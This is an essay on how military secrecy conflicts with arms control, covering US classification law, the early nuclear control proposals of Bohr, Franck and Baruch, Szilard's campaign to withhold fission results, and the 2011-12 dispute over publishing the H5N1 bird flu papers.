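# Military Secrecy, Urgency and Trust: Public Debate and Arms Control for AI, Biological and Nanotechnology Weapons

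## How military secrets are made, and what arms control asks states to reveal

Military secrecy keeps information about a state's weapons, plans and research from its rivals and, unavoidably, from most of its own citizens. Arms control is agreement between rival states to limit or give up weapons. The two conflict because a government that promises to give up a weapon usually has to convince others that it has done so, which means revealing the kind of information it would otherwise keep secret. This problem became familiar with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. It now arises for artificial intelligence, biology and, more speculatively, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), where much of the research is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

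There are roughly four views on military secrecy. Some people want military research in the open, where citizens and rivals can judge it. Others think secrecy keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading. A third group believes there is no time for debate or negotiation because a rival is about to pull ahead. A fourth looks for ways states can disclose just enough to show that they are keeping their commitments.

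The technologies are at very different stages. Armed forces already use AI to pick out objects in drone and satellite images, suggest targets, and steer some drones through the last seconds of an attack. Biological weapons are old, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them outright. The Soviet Union nevertheless ran a huge secret programme after signing it, and the US State Department has judged in recent years that Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes. Military nanotechnology mostly means better materials, such as very fine metal powders in explosives and propellants, plus coatings and small sensors. Nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines that worry some writers.

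### From an open paper to a closed programme

The United States is the easiest country in which to study how secrets are made, because its rules for classifying information are public. The Code of Federal Regulations bases its definition of classified information on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Most classification falls under the order. Congress has largely left the matter to presidents, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* criticized in September 2026. The main exception is nuclear weapon data.

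Suppose a university laboratory trains a program to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, and publishes the paper, the code and the error rates. Journalists, members of Congress, allied governments and a rival's engineers can all read about it. Officials could not classify the paper under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), for two reasons. The order bars them from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. It also lets them classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it.

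Now an army office hires the laboratory's spin-off company to adapt the program to find tanks under camouflage nets. Nothing is classified yet, but the company's reports start to carry the marking "controlled unclassified information", which is US government information that is not classified but is still restricted in handling and release. The glossary definition in the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* includes material that a company creates on the government's behalf. The tank-finder fits the category of Controlled Technical Information, which, according to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page, covers technical data and software with a military or space application but excludes whatever is already lawfully public. So the original paper stays on the web, but the tank version is not published. (The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports a June 2026 proposal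 to extend the handling duties to contractors of civilian agencies.) The public has lost sight of the project before anyone has declared anything secret. Legislators can still ask for the reports, allies can get them under an agreement, and rivals know the method but not the numbers.

The company also applies for a patent on its way of combining infrared and radar images. Patents normally make inventions public, but the government can block publication. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35*, the Commissioner of Patents shows applications that raise security concerns to the defence agencies, even when the government has no stake in the invention. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the commissioner must impose secrecy and withhold the patent. An order lasts one year and can be renewed repeatedly. In wartime it runs until a year after hostilities end, and in a declared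 national emergency until six months after the emergency ends. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose all claim to the invention. Inventors may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation, which can be modest. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who sued the Air Force over an order, settled in 2015 for $63,000, according to documents on the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page.

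According to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and the Navy accounted for 168 of them. The increase seems less dramatic given that 145 of the new orders were of the mildest type, which restricts export but lets the owner keep discussing the invention for ordinary business purposes, and that none fell on a purely private inventor. But 94 required full classified handling, up from 8. It is hard to say what would put the tank-finder in one group or the other, since the government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists (2018) looked into them.

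Then the army decides to field the system, and classification proper begins. Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret because its release would damage national security. The White House order reserves the first decision, called original classification, to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials who hold the authority in writing. Such an official must place the information in one of eight categories (weapons systems is one, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems another) and must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak would do. The size of that damage sets the level:

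- **Confidential:** a leak could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security. For the tank-finder, this might be the list of vehicles it recognises.
- **Secret:** the expected damage is "serious". The error rate against one particular camouflage net might qualify.
- **Top Secret:** the expected damage is "exceptionally grave". A paint pattern that makes the program overlook a tank altogether might belong here.

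The order does not define the threshold for serious damage, so officials must rely heavily on judgement. On paper, it favours disclosure. Officials in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and those in significant doubt about the level should choose the lower one. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment. Each secret needs an expiry date, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, although some information, such as the identity of a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret longer. Outsiders have little means of enforcing the preference for disclosure, because the rule about doubt creates no right enforceable in court.

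The official makes these choices once and writes them into a classification guide, which lists topics and the level assigned to each. Anyone with access who then copies, extracts or summarises the material carries the markings forward. This is called derivative classification. It requires training but no original authority, and it accounts for nearly all classification. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with a government-wide count, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The ratio is rough, because the data were poor enough that the overseers stopped collecting them, but it shows how many documents a single cautious line in a guide can affect. Over-classification, or marking information secret, or too highly secret, when its release would do little or no damage, can happen at either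 step.

Officials may also classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if combining them reveals something new that meets the test. This rule matters for anything built from data. For example, forty trial reports on the tank-finder, each harmless alone, might together show that it fails in snow.

Access now requires a security clearance (a finding that the person is eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. The chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces the strict wartime version of need-to-know to civilian science administrators in 1940, who adopted it largely to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Their secretary later thought they had carried it too far. Under need-to-know, the public might see only the tank-finder's name and a budget line. Members of the defence committees can get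 briefings, but most other legislators have no occasion to ask. Allies see what Washington agrees to share, and rivals have to rely on espionage.

Finally, suppose the army adapts the program to hunt the mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. A senior official may put this version in a special access programme, a classified project open only to named people, even among those cleared for secrets at that level. Most allies lose access too. Only a few officials, among them the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, can set up such a programme without the president, and only if a statute requires it or if they find the threat to the information exceptional and the normal controls insufficient. The White House order requires them to keep the number of programmes to "an absolute minimum". In the most sensitive cases, it also lets them limit access by the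 government's secrecy watchdog, the Information Security Oversight Office, to its director. A separate statute requires reports on military programmes to the defence committees of Congress, but the secretary can waive this requirement and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

Secrecy also leaves the rival knowing almost nothing. A lack of publications can reveal the topic of secret research, but not its content. In 1940 and 1941, American journals carried so few articles on the atomic nucleus that a Soviet expert concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. A rival who notices that vehicle-recognition researchers have stopped publishing can guess that something is going on, but has no way to learn whether it threatens the missiles.

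### Nuclear data, secret from birth

None of these steps applies in the same way to nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is restricted from the moment it exists, even if no official has acted and the author does not work for the government. In principle, a physicist working at home could come up with Restricted Data that they have no right to possess.

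The government has seldom applied this to private people. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts how *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies in 1950, at the Atomic Energy Commission's request, because of a few sentences by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 the government won a court order stopping *The Progressive* from printing an article on the same subject, then dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

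"Born secret" now overstates the rule somewhat. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, new nuclear information becomes Restricted Data only after an Energy Department official weighs its value to public discussion and finds that its release would cause undue risk. For private work, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can make this decision, in writing and with a public notice. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser method for enriching uranium. Yet a document awaiting a ruling must be protected as at least Secret, so the old presumption still applies until the ruling is made. The same rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data to confirm or correct suspected Restricted Data in published sources, so those who know whether a published bomb design is right must stay out of the public argument about it.

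The Act also ties secrecy directly to arms control. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code bars the United States from exchanging Restricted Data with other nations, apart from listed forms of cooperation, until "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses exist. This is somewhat circular, because building such safeguards may require revealing some of the data to other nations.

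Other major powers have similar classification levels under different rules. Britain has used OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET since 2014 by government policy, and punishes leaks under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which offers no public-interest defence, and the National Security Act 2023. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets sets three levels, with normal limits of 30, 20 and 10 years, and extends well into economic and scientific affairs. Its 2024 revision added "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets and loosely resemble the American controlled unclassified category. Russia's 1993 law also has three levels, the highest called "of special importance", but the treason article of its criminal code probably affects researchers more. Courts have given long sentences to hypersonics scientists from Novosibirsk whose colleagues insisted that the papers at issue had passed a secrecy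 review. Russian physicists may not learn what counts as secret until they are on trial, whereas American contractors can usually find out beforehand.

### What other states need to know

Confidence-building measures are the least demanding form of arms control. They are steps, such as notifications, declarations, visits and hotlines, that let states reassure each other without limiting their weapons. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states undertook to announce large military manoeuvres three weeks ahead. Even these announcements disclose facts that an army would rather keep secret, such as dates, places and numbers of troops. For the launcher-hunting programme, a state would at least have to admit that the programme exists, but even the existence of a special access programme may be secret.

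Verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement, requires states to reveal more. If two nuclear powers agreed never to train recognition software on each other's missile launchers, an inspector would want the list of objects the software recognises and its error rates, which the guide marked Confidential and Secret. Handing them over might prove good faith, but it might also show the other side how to hide its tanks. This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses to attack. Negotiators have devised inspection rules and measuring devices to reduce this trade-off, mostly for nuclear and chemical sites.

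States can avoid some of the difficulty by using national technical means, their own satellites and sensors, to monitor others from outside their territory. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment. That worked tolerably well because missile silos are large and do not move. Satellites cannot detect software, however, and a small laboratory growing a pathogen looks like any other building from orbit. States also keep their monitoring capabilities secret. The United States did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978, six years after signing agreements that depended on them, and a government that accuses another of cheating still has to decide how much evidence it can show without revealing what it can detect.

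All of this takes time, and strategic urgency is the belief that delay for review or negotiation is dangerous because a rival may soon gain a decisive lead. The belief may be correct in a given case, but it concerns the rival's most closely held work, so outsiders cannot easily check it. Officials who hold it also have a reason to tighten their own secrecy as they speed up. A US presidential memo of June 2026 combined speed with secrecy. The journalist DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memo called for deeper partnerships with AI companies while directing agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order from the same month, requires agencies to build a classified process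 for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. Private companies make those models and sell many of them to the public, but the government can classify its test results because it produces them.

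## The case for openness

Physicists working on the atomic bomb made the best-known case against military secrecy before the first test. They did not want to publish everything they knew, but they expected other countries to catch up within a few years and thought that hiding the work from an ally would make a later agreement much harder to reach. Critics in Washington later added the domestic argument that secrecy lets officials hide their mistakes and shuts out the people those mistakes affect.

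### Bohr's attempt to tell Moscow early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the American and British atomic bomb project when he reached England. From early 1944 he urged both governments to approach the Soviet Union, their wartime ally, before the bomb was ready. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from his wartime memoranda.

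Bohr argued that other industrial countries would also manage to build the bomb, because the project, though enormous, was smaller than physicists had expected, and each advance made the explosive material easier to produce. A promise not to build bombs would not be enough to stop them, since a government could prepare in secret. States would have to open their industry to each other, including military preparations, and none would agree to that without a guarantee of its own security. He thought governments would find out whether the others were sincere by discussing what each was prepared to give up, so trust did not have to come first.

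The offer also had to come early, because an ally could take it as friendly advice during the war, but it would look like "an attempt at coercion" once rivals had begun their own programmes. The first conversation need not reveal much. Bohr proposed only to ask what each partner would do if physics, whose outlines were common knowledge, made such a weapon possible. All sides would make far larger disclosures later, opening every major technical enterprise to international control.

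President Roosevelt heard Bohr out in August 1944. A month later, in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* ("tube alloys" was the British code name for the project), Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea of informing the world and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. They kept the agreement so secret that American officials had no authenticated copy when Roosevelt died. The Secretary of War had to ask the British for one, according to an editors' note to the State Department's text of the agreement.

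Stalin might not have responded to an early approach. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr knew an open world would be out of character for the Soviet Union, and wanted to consult it very early for that reason. But silence also did harm. Soviet spies were already reporting on the project, so Stalin knew about the bomb and knew that his allies were hiding it from him.

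By 1948 Bohr had gone further and suggested to the US Secretary of State that America offer full mutual openness outright. He thought even a refusal would do some good, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its cause. The 1950 letter made the proposal public. It called for an "open world" with common knowledge of social conditions and technical enterprises, including military preparations, in every country, and it warned that medical science had also produced means of killing on a terrifying scale. Bohr conceded that closed societies would have to change more than open ones. That seems to weaken the inference from refusal to lack of confidence, since a government might refuse because openness would require it to change more, whatever its intentions towards its neighbours.

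### The Franck Report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German émigré James Franck, sent the government a secret report on the bomb's political effects. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and the Soviet Union probably had uranium somewhere on its territory. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. This was a good forecast, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

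The committee thought that only a lack of mutual trust prevented an agreement, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. A country that built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would have trouble persuading anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. Franck and colleagues therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

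The advice to hold a demonstration was conditional, though people tend to forget this. If the government saw little chance of international control, the committee said, it should avoid even a demonstration, keep other countries guessing, and use the time to extend its lead. The committee also recognized a drawback: continued secret work might itself arouse distrust. The report therefore supports openness as a way to reach an agreement, but gives a reason for secrecy if no agreement is in sight. In either case, the committee held, "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without real controls.

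The report had little effect. According to Michael Krepon (2011), the Secretary of War's advisers, including Oppenheimer, found it unpersuasive. Army censors inked out a full sentence even in the original.

### What Washington offered in 1946

Others inside the government had reached similar conclusions. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, recorded telling Roosevelt in September 1944 that nearly all aspects of the project should become public once the war ended or the bomb was used. Bush and the chemist James Conant expected the American lead to last three or four years, and according to *The Manhattan Project*, their ideas contributed to the first American plan for international control.

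That plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came out in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It concluded that inspectors alone could not police a ban on bombs. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share most of their production steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of any rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and look into industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

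The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed changing what inspectors had to look for. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material, and leave safer work to nations and companies. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at motives, because anyone else operating such a plant would be a warning sign in itself.

The United States would release information in stages, starting with enough theory for other governments to judge the proposal. It would disclose most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, then industrial know-how, and finally how to build the bomb. Dean Acheson's committee, which supervised the work, estimated that the first disclosures might cut as much as a year from a capable rival's five-year programme. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs immediately.

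President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and the stages but added "condign punishments" for violators, which none of the five great powers could veto. States would have to let inspectors come and go freely and accept continuous surveys of their uranium and thorium. America would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working, and would release little more information until states had ratified the treaty.

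Moscow wanted the opposite order. Walter Bedell Smith (1946), the US ambassador there, reported in a cable that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, had proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko also objected to losing the veto. nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, correctly emphasizes that the United States could count on a majority.

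Soviet diplomats complained for decades that inspection without disarmament was espionage, and the terms of the Baruch Plan help explain why. The Authority's first task would have been to find out where Soviet uranium was, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. A reliable map of Soviet mines and plants would have given American war planners, who had poor maps of the country, a list of targets. Inspectors might also have found the Soviet bomb project, whose first reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Stalin may not have wanted a deal on any terms. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

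American officials had their own reasons not to move first. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, and the bomb seemed to offset it. Baruch said that a country would need more than words before giving up its "winning weapons", and warned that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. Barnard and colleagues had reassured American readers that the bomb plants would stay on American soil during the transition, leaving the United States well placed if the plan collapsed, but this probably did not reassure anyone in Moscow.

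On 30 December the UN commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote achieved nothing without Soviet consent. The episode is a poor test of Bohr's original idea, because the offer came after Hiroshima from a country with a nuclear monopoly, which is roughly what he had warned against. It does show that openness is harder when one side must reveal its secrets before the other gives up its weapons.

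### Fear, error and consent

Advocates of openness often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One argument for openness is that secrecy makes rivals assume the worst. Records showing that leaders armed because they lacked information, or relaxed once they had it, would support this argument, while cases of well-informed rivals arming anyway would weaken it. The Soviet Union in the 1940s is a difficult case for the argument. *A Culture of Secrecy*, a chapter in the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, describes the Smyth Report, a general history of the bomb project that Washington published in August 1945. Stalin, who also had good intelligence, ordered an all-out bomb programme that same month.

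The late 1980s are more encouraging. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), held in Copenhagen for the 75th anniversary of Bohr's letter, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel credits the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov with opening Soviet nuclear weapon and missile defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. He argues that this helped to end the arms race. It probably did, but Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the reassurance came from this scrutiny and how much from the new policy.

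Another argument for openness is that secrecy keeps errors from being caught. Cases in which outsiders corrected a secret judgement once they saw it, or had the right answer all along, would support this. Secrecy would be less to blame if experts working in the open made the same mistakes, or if reviewers with security clearance caught them in time.

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, offered two main examples. Moynihan recalls one of them in *Chairman's Foreword*. In 1960 the researcher Lloyd Free surveyed 1,000 Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. US agencies received the results, but a year later the United States backed the Bay of Pigs invasion, which relied on a popular revolt that never came. The correct information was public, and officials used to trusting secrets seem to have ignored it. The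 idea that a wider debate would have stopped the invasion is plausible but speculative.

The second example is the size of the Soviet economy. In 1990 American intelligence agencies put it at 52 per cent of the US economy, while the president's chief economist thought it was about a third. *After the Fall*, another chapter of the commission's report, puts the gap at $900 billion and attributes it partly to secrecy, because the data behind the early estimates were secret. But it also says that the CIA had published its estimates since 1959 and that economists in general missed the Soviet stagnation. The error looks more like a failure of the economics profession than a result of secrecy. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that turned out not to exist, better supports the commission's argument.

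The remaining claim is that secrecy takes decisions away from the people who live with the consequences. This is partly a moral claim, and no experiment could settle it. But evidence can show who was kept from knowing a secret, whether legislators with access represented them effectively, and what the public chose when it had the facts. The American bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970 is hard to defend by this standard. The Cambodians and Vietnamese under the bombs knew about it, but American citizens did not learn of it until 1973, and the Nixon administration had told only a handful of friendly legislators. Citizens also had no real part in the decision to build the hydrogen bomb.

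Openness might not have produced the decisions its advocates wanted. Franck and colleagues doubted that Americans would support using the bomb on cities if they understood its effects, partly because polls showed that they opposed using poison gas. A Gallup poll taken just after Hiroshima found that 85 per cent approved of using the bomb. Respondents knew little about radiation and answered as the war was ending, so the poll does not quite refute Franck and colleagues. Still, the case for consent has to rest on the public's right to make decisions, including bad ones.

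### Secrecy as regulation, and what advocates want now

Moynihan's most original idea was to treat secrecy as a form of government regulation that restricts what people know rather than what they do. Agencies have to publish ordinary regulations, but people usually cannot tell what secrecy keeps from them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gave citizens a way to question and challenge regulations, except in military and foreign affairs. The commission wanted to bring secrecy under similar controls.

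The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. Secrets would lapse after ten years unless an agency renewed them, and after thirty unless release would do demonstrable harm. A national centre would coordinate the declassification of a backlog of more than 1.5 billion pages over 25 years old. The commission still wanted strict protection for information such as informants' names, and argued that officials would guard real secrets better if they classified less. Its vice chairman, Larry Combest, was more cautious, and warned that hasty bulk releases could reveal intelligence methods to anyone patient enough to sift through them.

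Congress never passed the law. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a private research group, told Congress in testimony printed by Unredacted that President Obama had created a declassification centre by executive order in 2009, but that most of the other recommendations had come to nothing. Blanton again asked for a classification statute. But a law may not be the only way to achieve openness. In *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Energy Department had declassified more after 1993 than in the previous five decades combined, on its own secretary's initiative. He added that Congress had opposed much of the executive branch's effort to reduce secrecy.

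Arms control groups today mostly ask governments for numbers. The Federation of American Scientists presses them to publish the size of their nuclear stockpiles, a figure the United States has disclosed for its own stockpile in some years and withheld in others. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, which von Hippel helped to found, wants nuclear-armed states to declare their warheads and their stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, with more detail over time. These proposals don't require a state to publish weapon designs, and they ask for much less openness than Bohr had in mind when he called for an open world.

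## The case for secrecy

The Franck committee favoured openness, but it advised the American government to keep other countries guessing if no agreement was in sight. Defenders of secrecy think there is usually no agreement in sight. Their case requires only that some information does more harm in the wrong hands than good in public, even if officials classify the wrong things and secrets do not last for ever.

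A rival who knows about a capability can counter it. Britain read much of Germany's radio traffic during the Second World War because German commanders trusted their Enigma cipher machines. If they had learned of the codebreaking, they could have changed their procedures within weeks. The British public did not hear about it until 1974. A rival can also copy a design. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed the American plutonium bomb, whose plans the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had handed over. Historians usually think the plans saved Soviet physicists a year or two. Finally, a rival can exploit a weakness. If the army's tank-finding software fails in snow, a rival who reads the trial reports will move its tanks when it snows.

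These worries would fade if the rivals became friends, but some knowledge is dangerous whoever has it. A recipe for a contagious and deadly virus gives no particular state an advantage, and even a government that rejected such weapons would have reason to keep the recipe from everyone.

Officials can overestimate the harm from a leak. In 1943 Congressman Andrew May told reporters that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges to explode at too shallow a depth. The admiral in charge of the Pacific submarines later blamed May for the loss of ten boats and 800 men. A Navy study after the war concluded that the Japanese had never discovered how deep the submarines could dive.

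### Which weapons to hide

A secret weapon cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call the film one of the most insightful works on the subject.

Earlier scholars mostly thought that states had little reason to reveal weapons that depend on secrecy. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (International Security, winter 2019/20), the political scientists Green and Long argue that a long peacetime rivalry can give them one. A state may never fight with the weapon, so it can benefit politically only by letting its rival know about it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated, since the owner then loses less if the rival counters it, or if the rival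 may be unable to counter it.

By this reasoning, a state should hide its code-breaking and the software flaws it has found, because a target that learns of them can quickly change the cipher or patch the program, and the attacker may not find another way in. A missile submarine deters only if the rival knows that it exists and can fire, so a navy advertises the submarine and hides its position. The US Navy made public only part of its plans to hunt Soviet missile submarines. In 1986 it said that it would go after them early in a war, but it kept quiet about how it tracked them. John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had already helped it to understand that it needed quieter submarines, but it could not quickly make its older ones quieter.

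So the theory makes a better case for hiding methods than for hiding a weapon's existence. It doesn't settle how much a rival learns from seeing the weapon displayed. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) examine the risk that the technology will spread in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*. Governments also seem to make these choices rather haphazardly. The Washington think tank CSBA complains that the Pentagon has not rethought what to reveal, and when, for its competition with China and Russia, which already disclose selectively.

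### Szilard's campaign

The best historical case for secrecy involves scientists who censored themselves. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear explosives in 1933, five years before anyone split uranium. In 1935, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists disliked the idea of secrecy and did not think a chain reaction would work.

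News of fission reached New York in January 1939. When Szilard suggested to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, that they keep their work on it secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" They next needed to find out how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, because the reaction sustains itself if at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus. By mid-March, Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had estimated about two. They finished writing up the work on the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, sent it to the *Physical Review*, and then asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked this but went along with the majority.

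Szilard's circle then cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's group was doing the same experiments. Under the Szilard circle's plan, physicists would still submit papers to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate only among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Prominent British physicists and a group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

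Joliot refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also feared losing credit, and with it funding for nuclear power research. They doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany for long, and an inaccurate American press report had led them to believe that the main result was already out. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, a British physicist alerted his government, and official research began in both countries.

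The campaign was more successful in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The figure mattered because a reactor using natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually sided with Szilard. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later called plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that route anyway in June. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on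 fission, without any government involvement.

### The graphite figure

Weart thought that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a good moderator has a low figure. Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon was 3.0. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg tested the best German industrial graphite, a form of carbon, and concluded that carbon itself absorbed about 7.5. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction could occur above 7.8. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which is made with a rare, heavy form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he would presumably have asked what was wrong with his graphite.

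Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the wartime measurements with modern data and translated the German reports. Bothe's graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, and Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron within months. The German army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but still rejected carbon because it thought that making a purer product was practically impossible.

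The army was probably right about that. The purest graphite came from petroleum coke, and German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Germany was short of coke even for steel. American physicists had also come close to giving up on graphite, until they learned in the winter of 1941-42 of an exceptionally pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company. Fermi's figure was also less reliable than it looks. It is close to the 3.15 or so that modern calculations give, but Park and colleagues think that this was because of errors in the experiment, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

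The withheld figure therefore seems to have contributed little to the German choice of heavy water. If it had been published, German physicists would have learned that pure carbon was worth having, but they would still have had to obtain it. The French paper of April 1939 is better evidence for Szilard's position, because its publication led governments to start programmes.

### The bird flu papers

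The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information. His catalogue includes data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a virus, and idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. It also includes attention hazards, where publicity points malicious people towards facts that were already available. Bostrom did not conclude that secrecy is generally the better policy, and he gave no formula for weighing these harms against the benefits of knowledge.

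A dispute that began the same year showed how hard this weighing is. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus rarely spread from person to person, but more than half of the patients with confirmed infections had died. The two groups submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them.

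In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any details that would let someone repeat the work. In Bostrom's terms, it wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them. The following January, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year.

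Officials never found a workable way to share the details selectively. The people with a claim to see them worked in many countries, including those where the virus was killing poultry and people, and details shared that widely would probably have leaked. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. On 30 March the board reversed its position and backed publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's.

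The board found the revised papers clearer about the risks, and Fouchier explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Members now judged that the details would not immediately enable anyone to do harm and might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. They also worried about damaging international cooperation on flu. Part of their evidence came from a classified briefing, so the public could not fully check the case for openness. Michael Osterholm, who was in the minority, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

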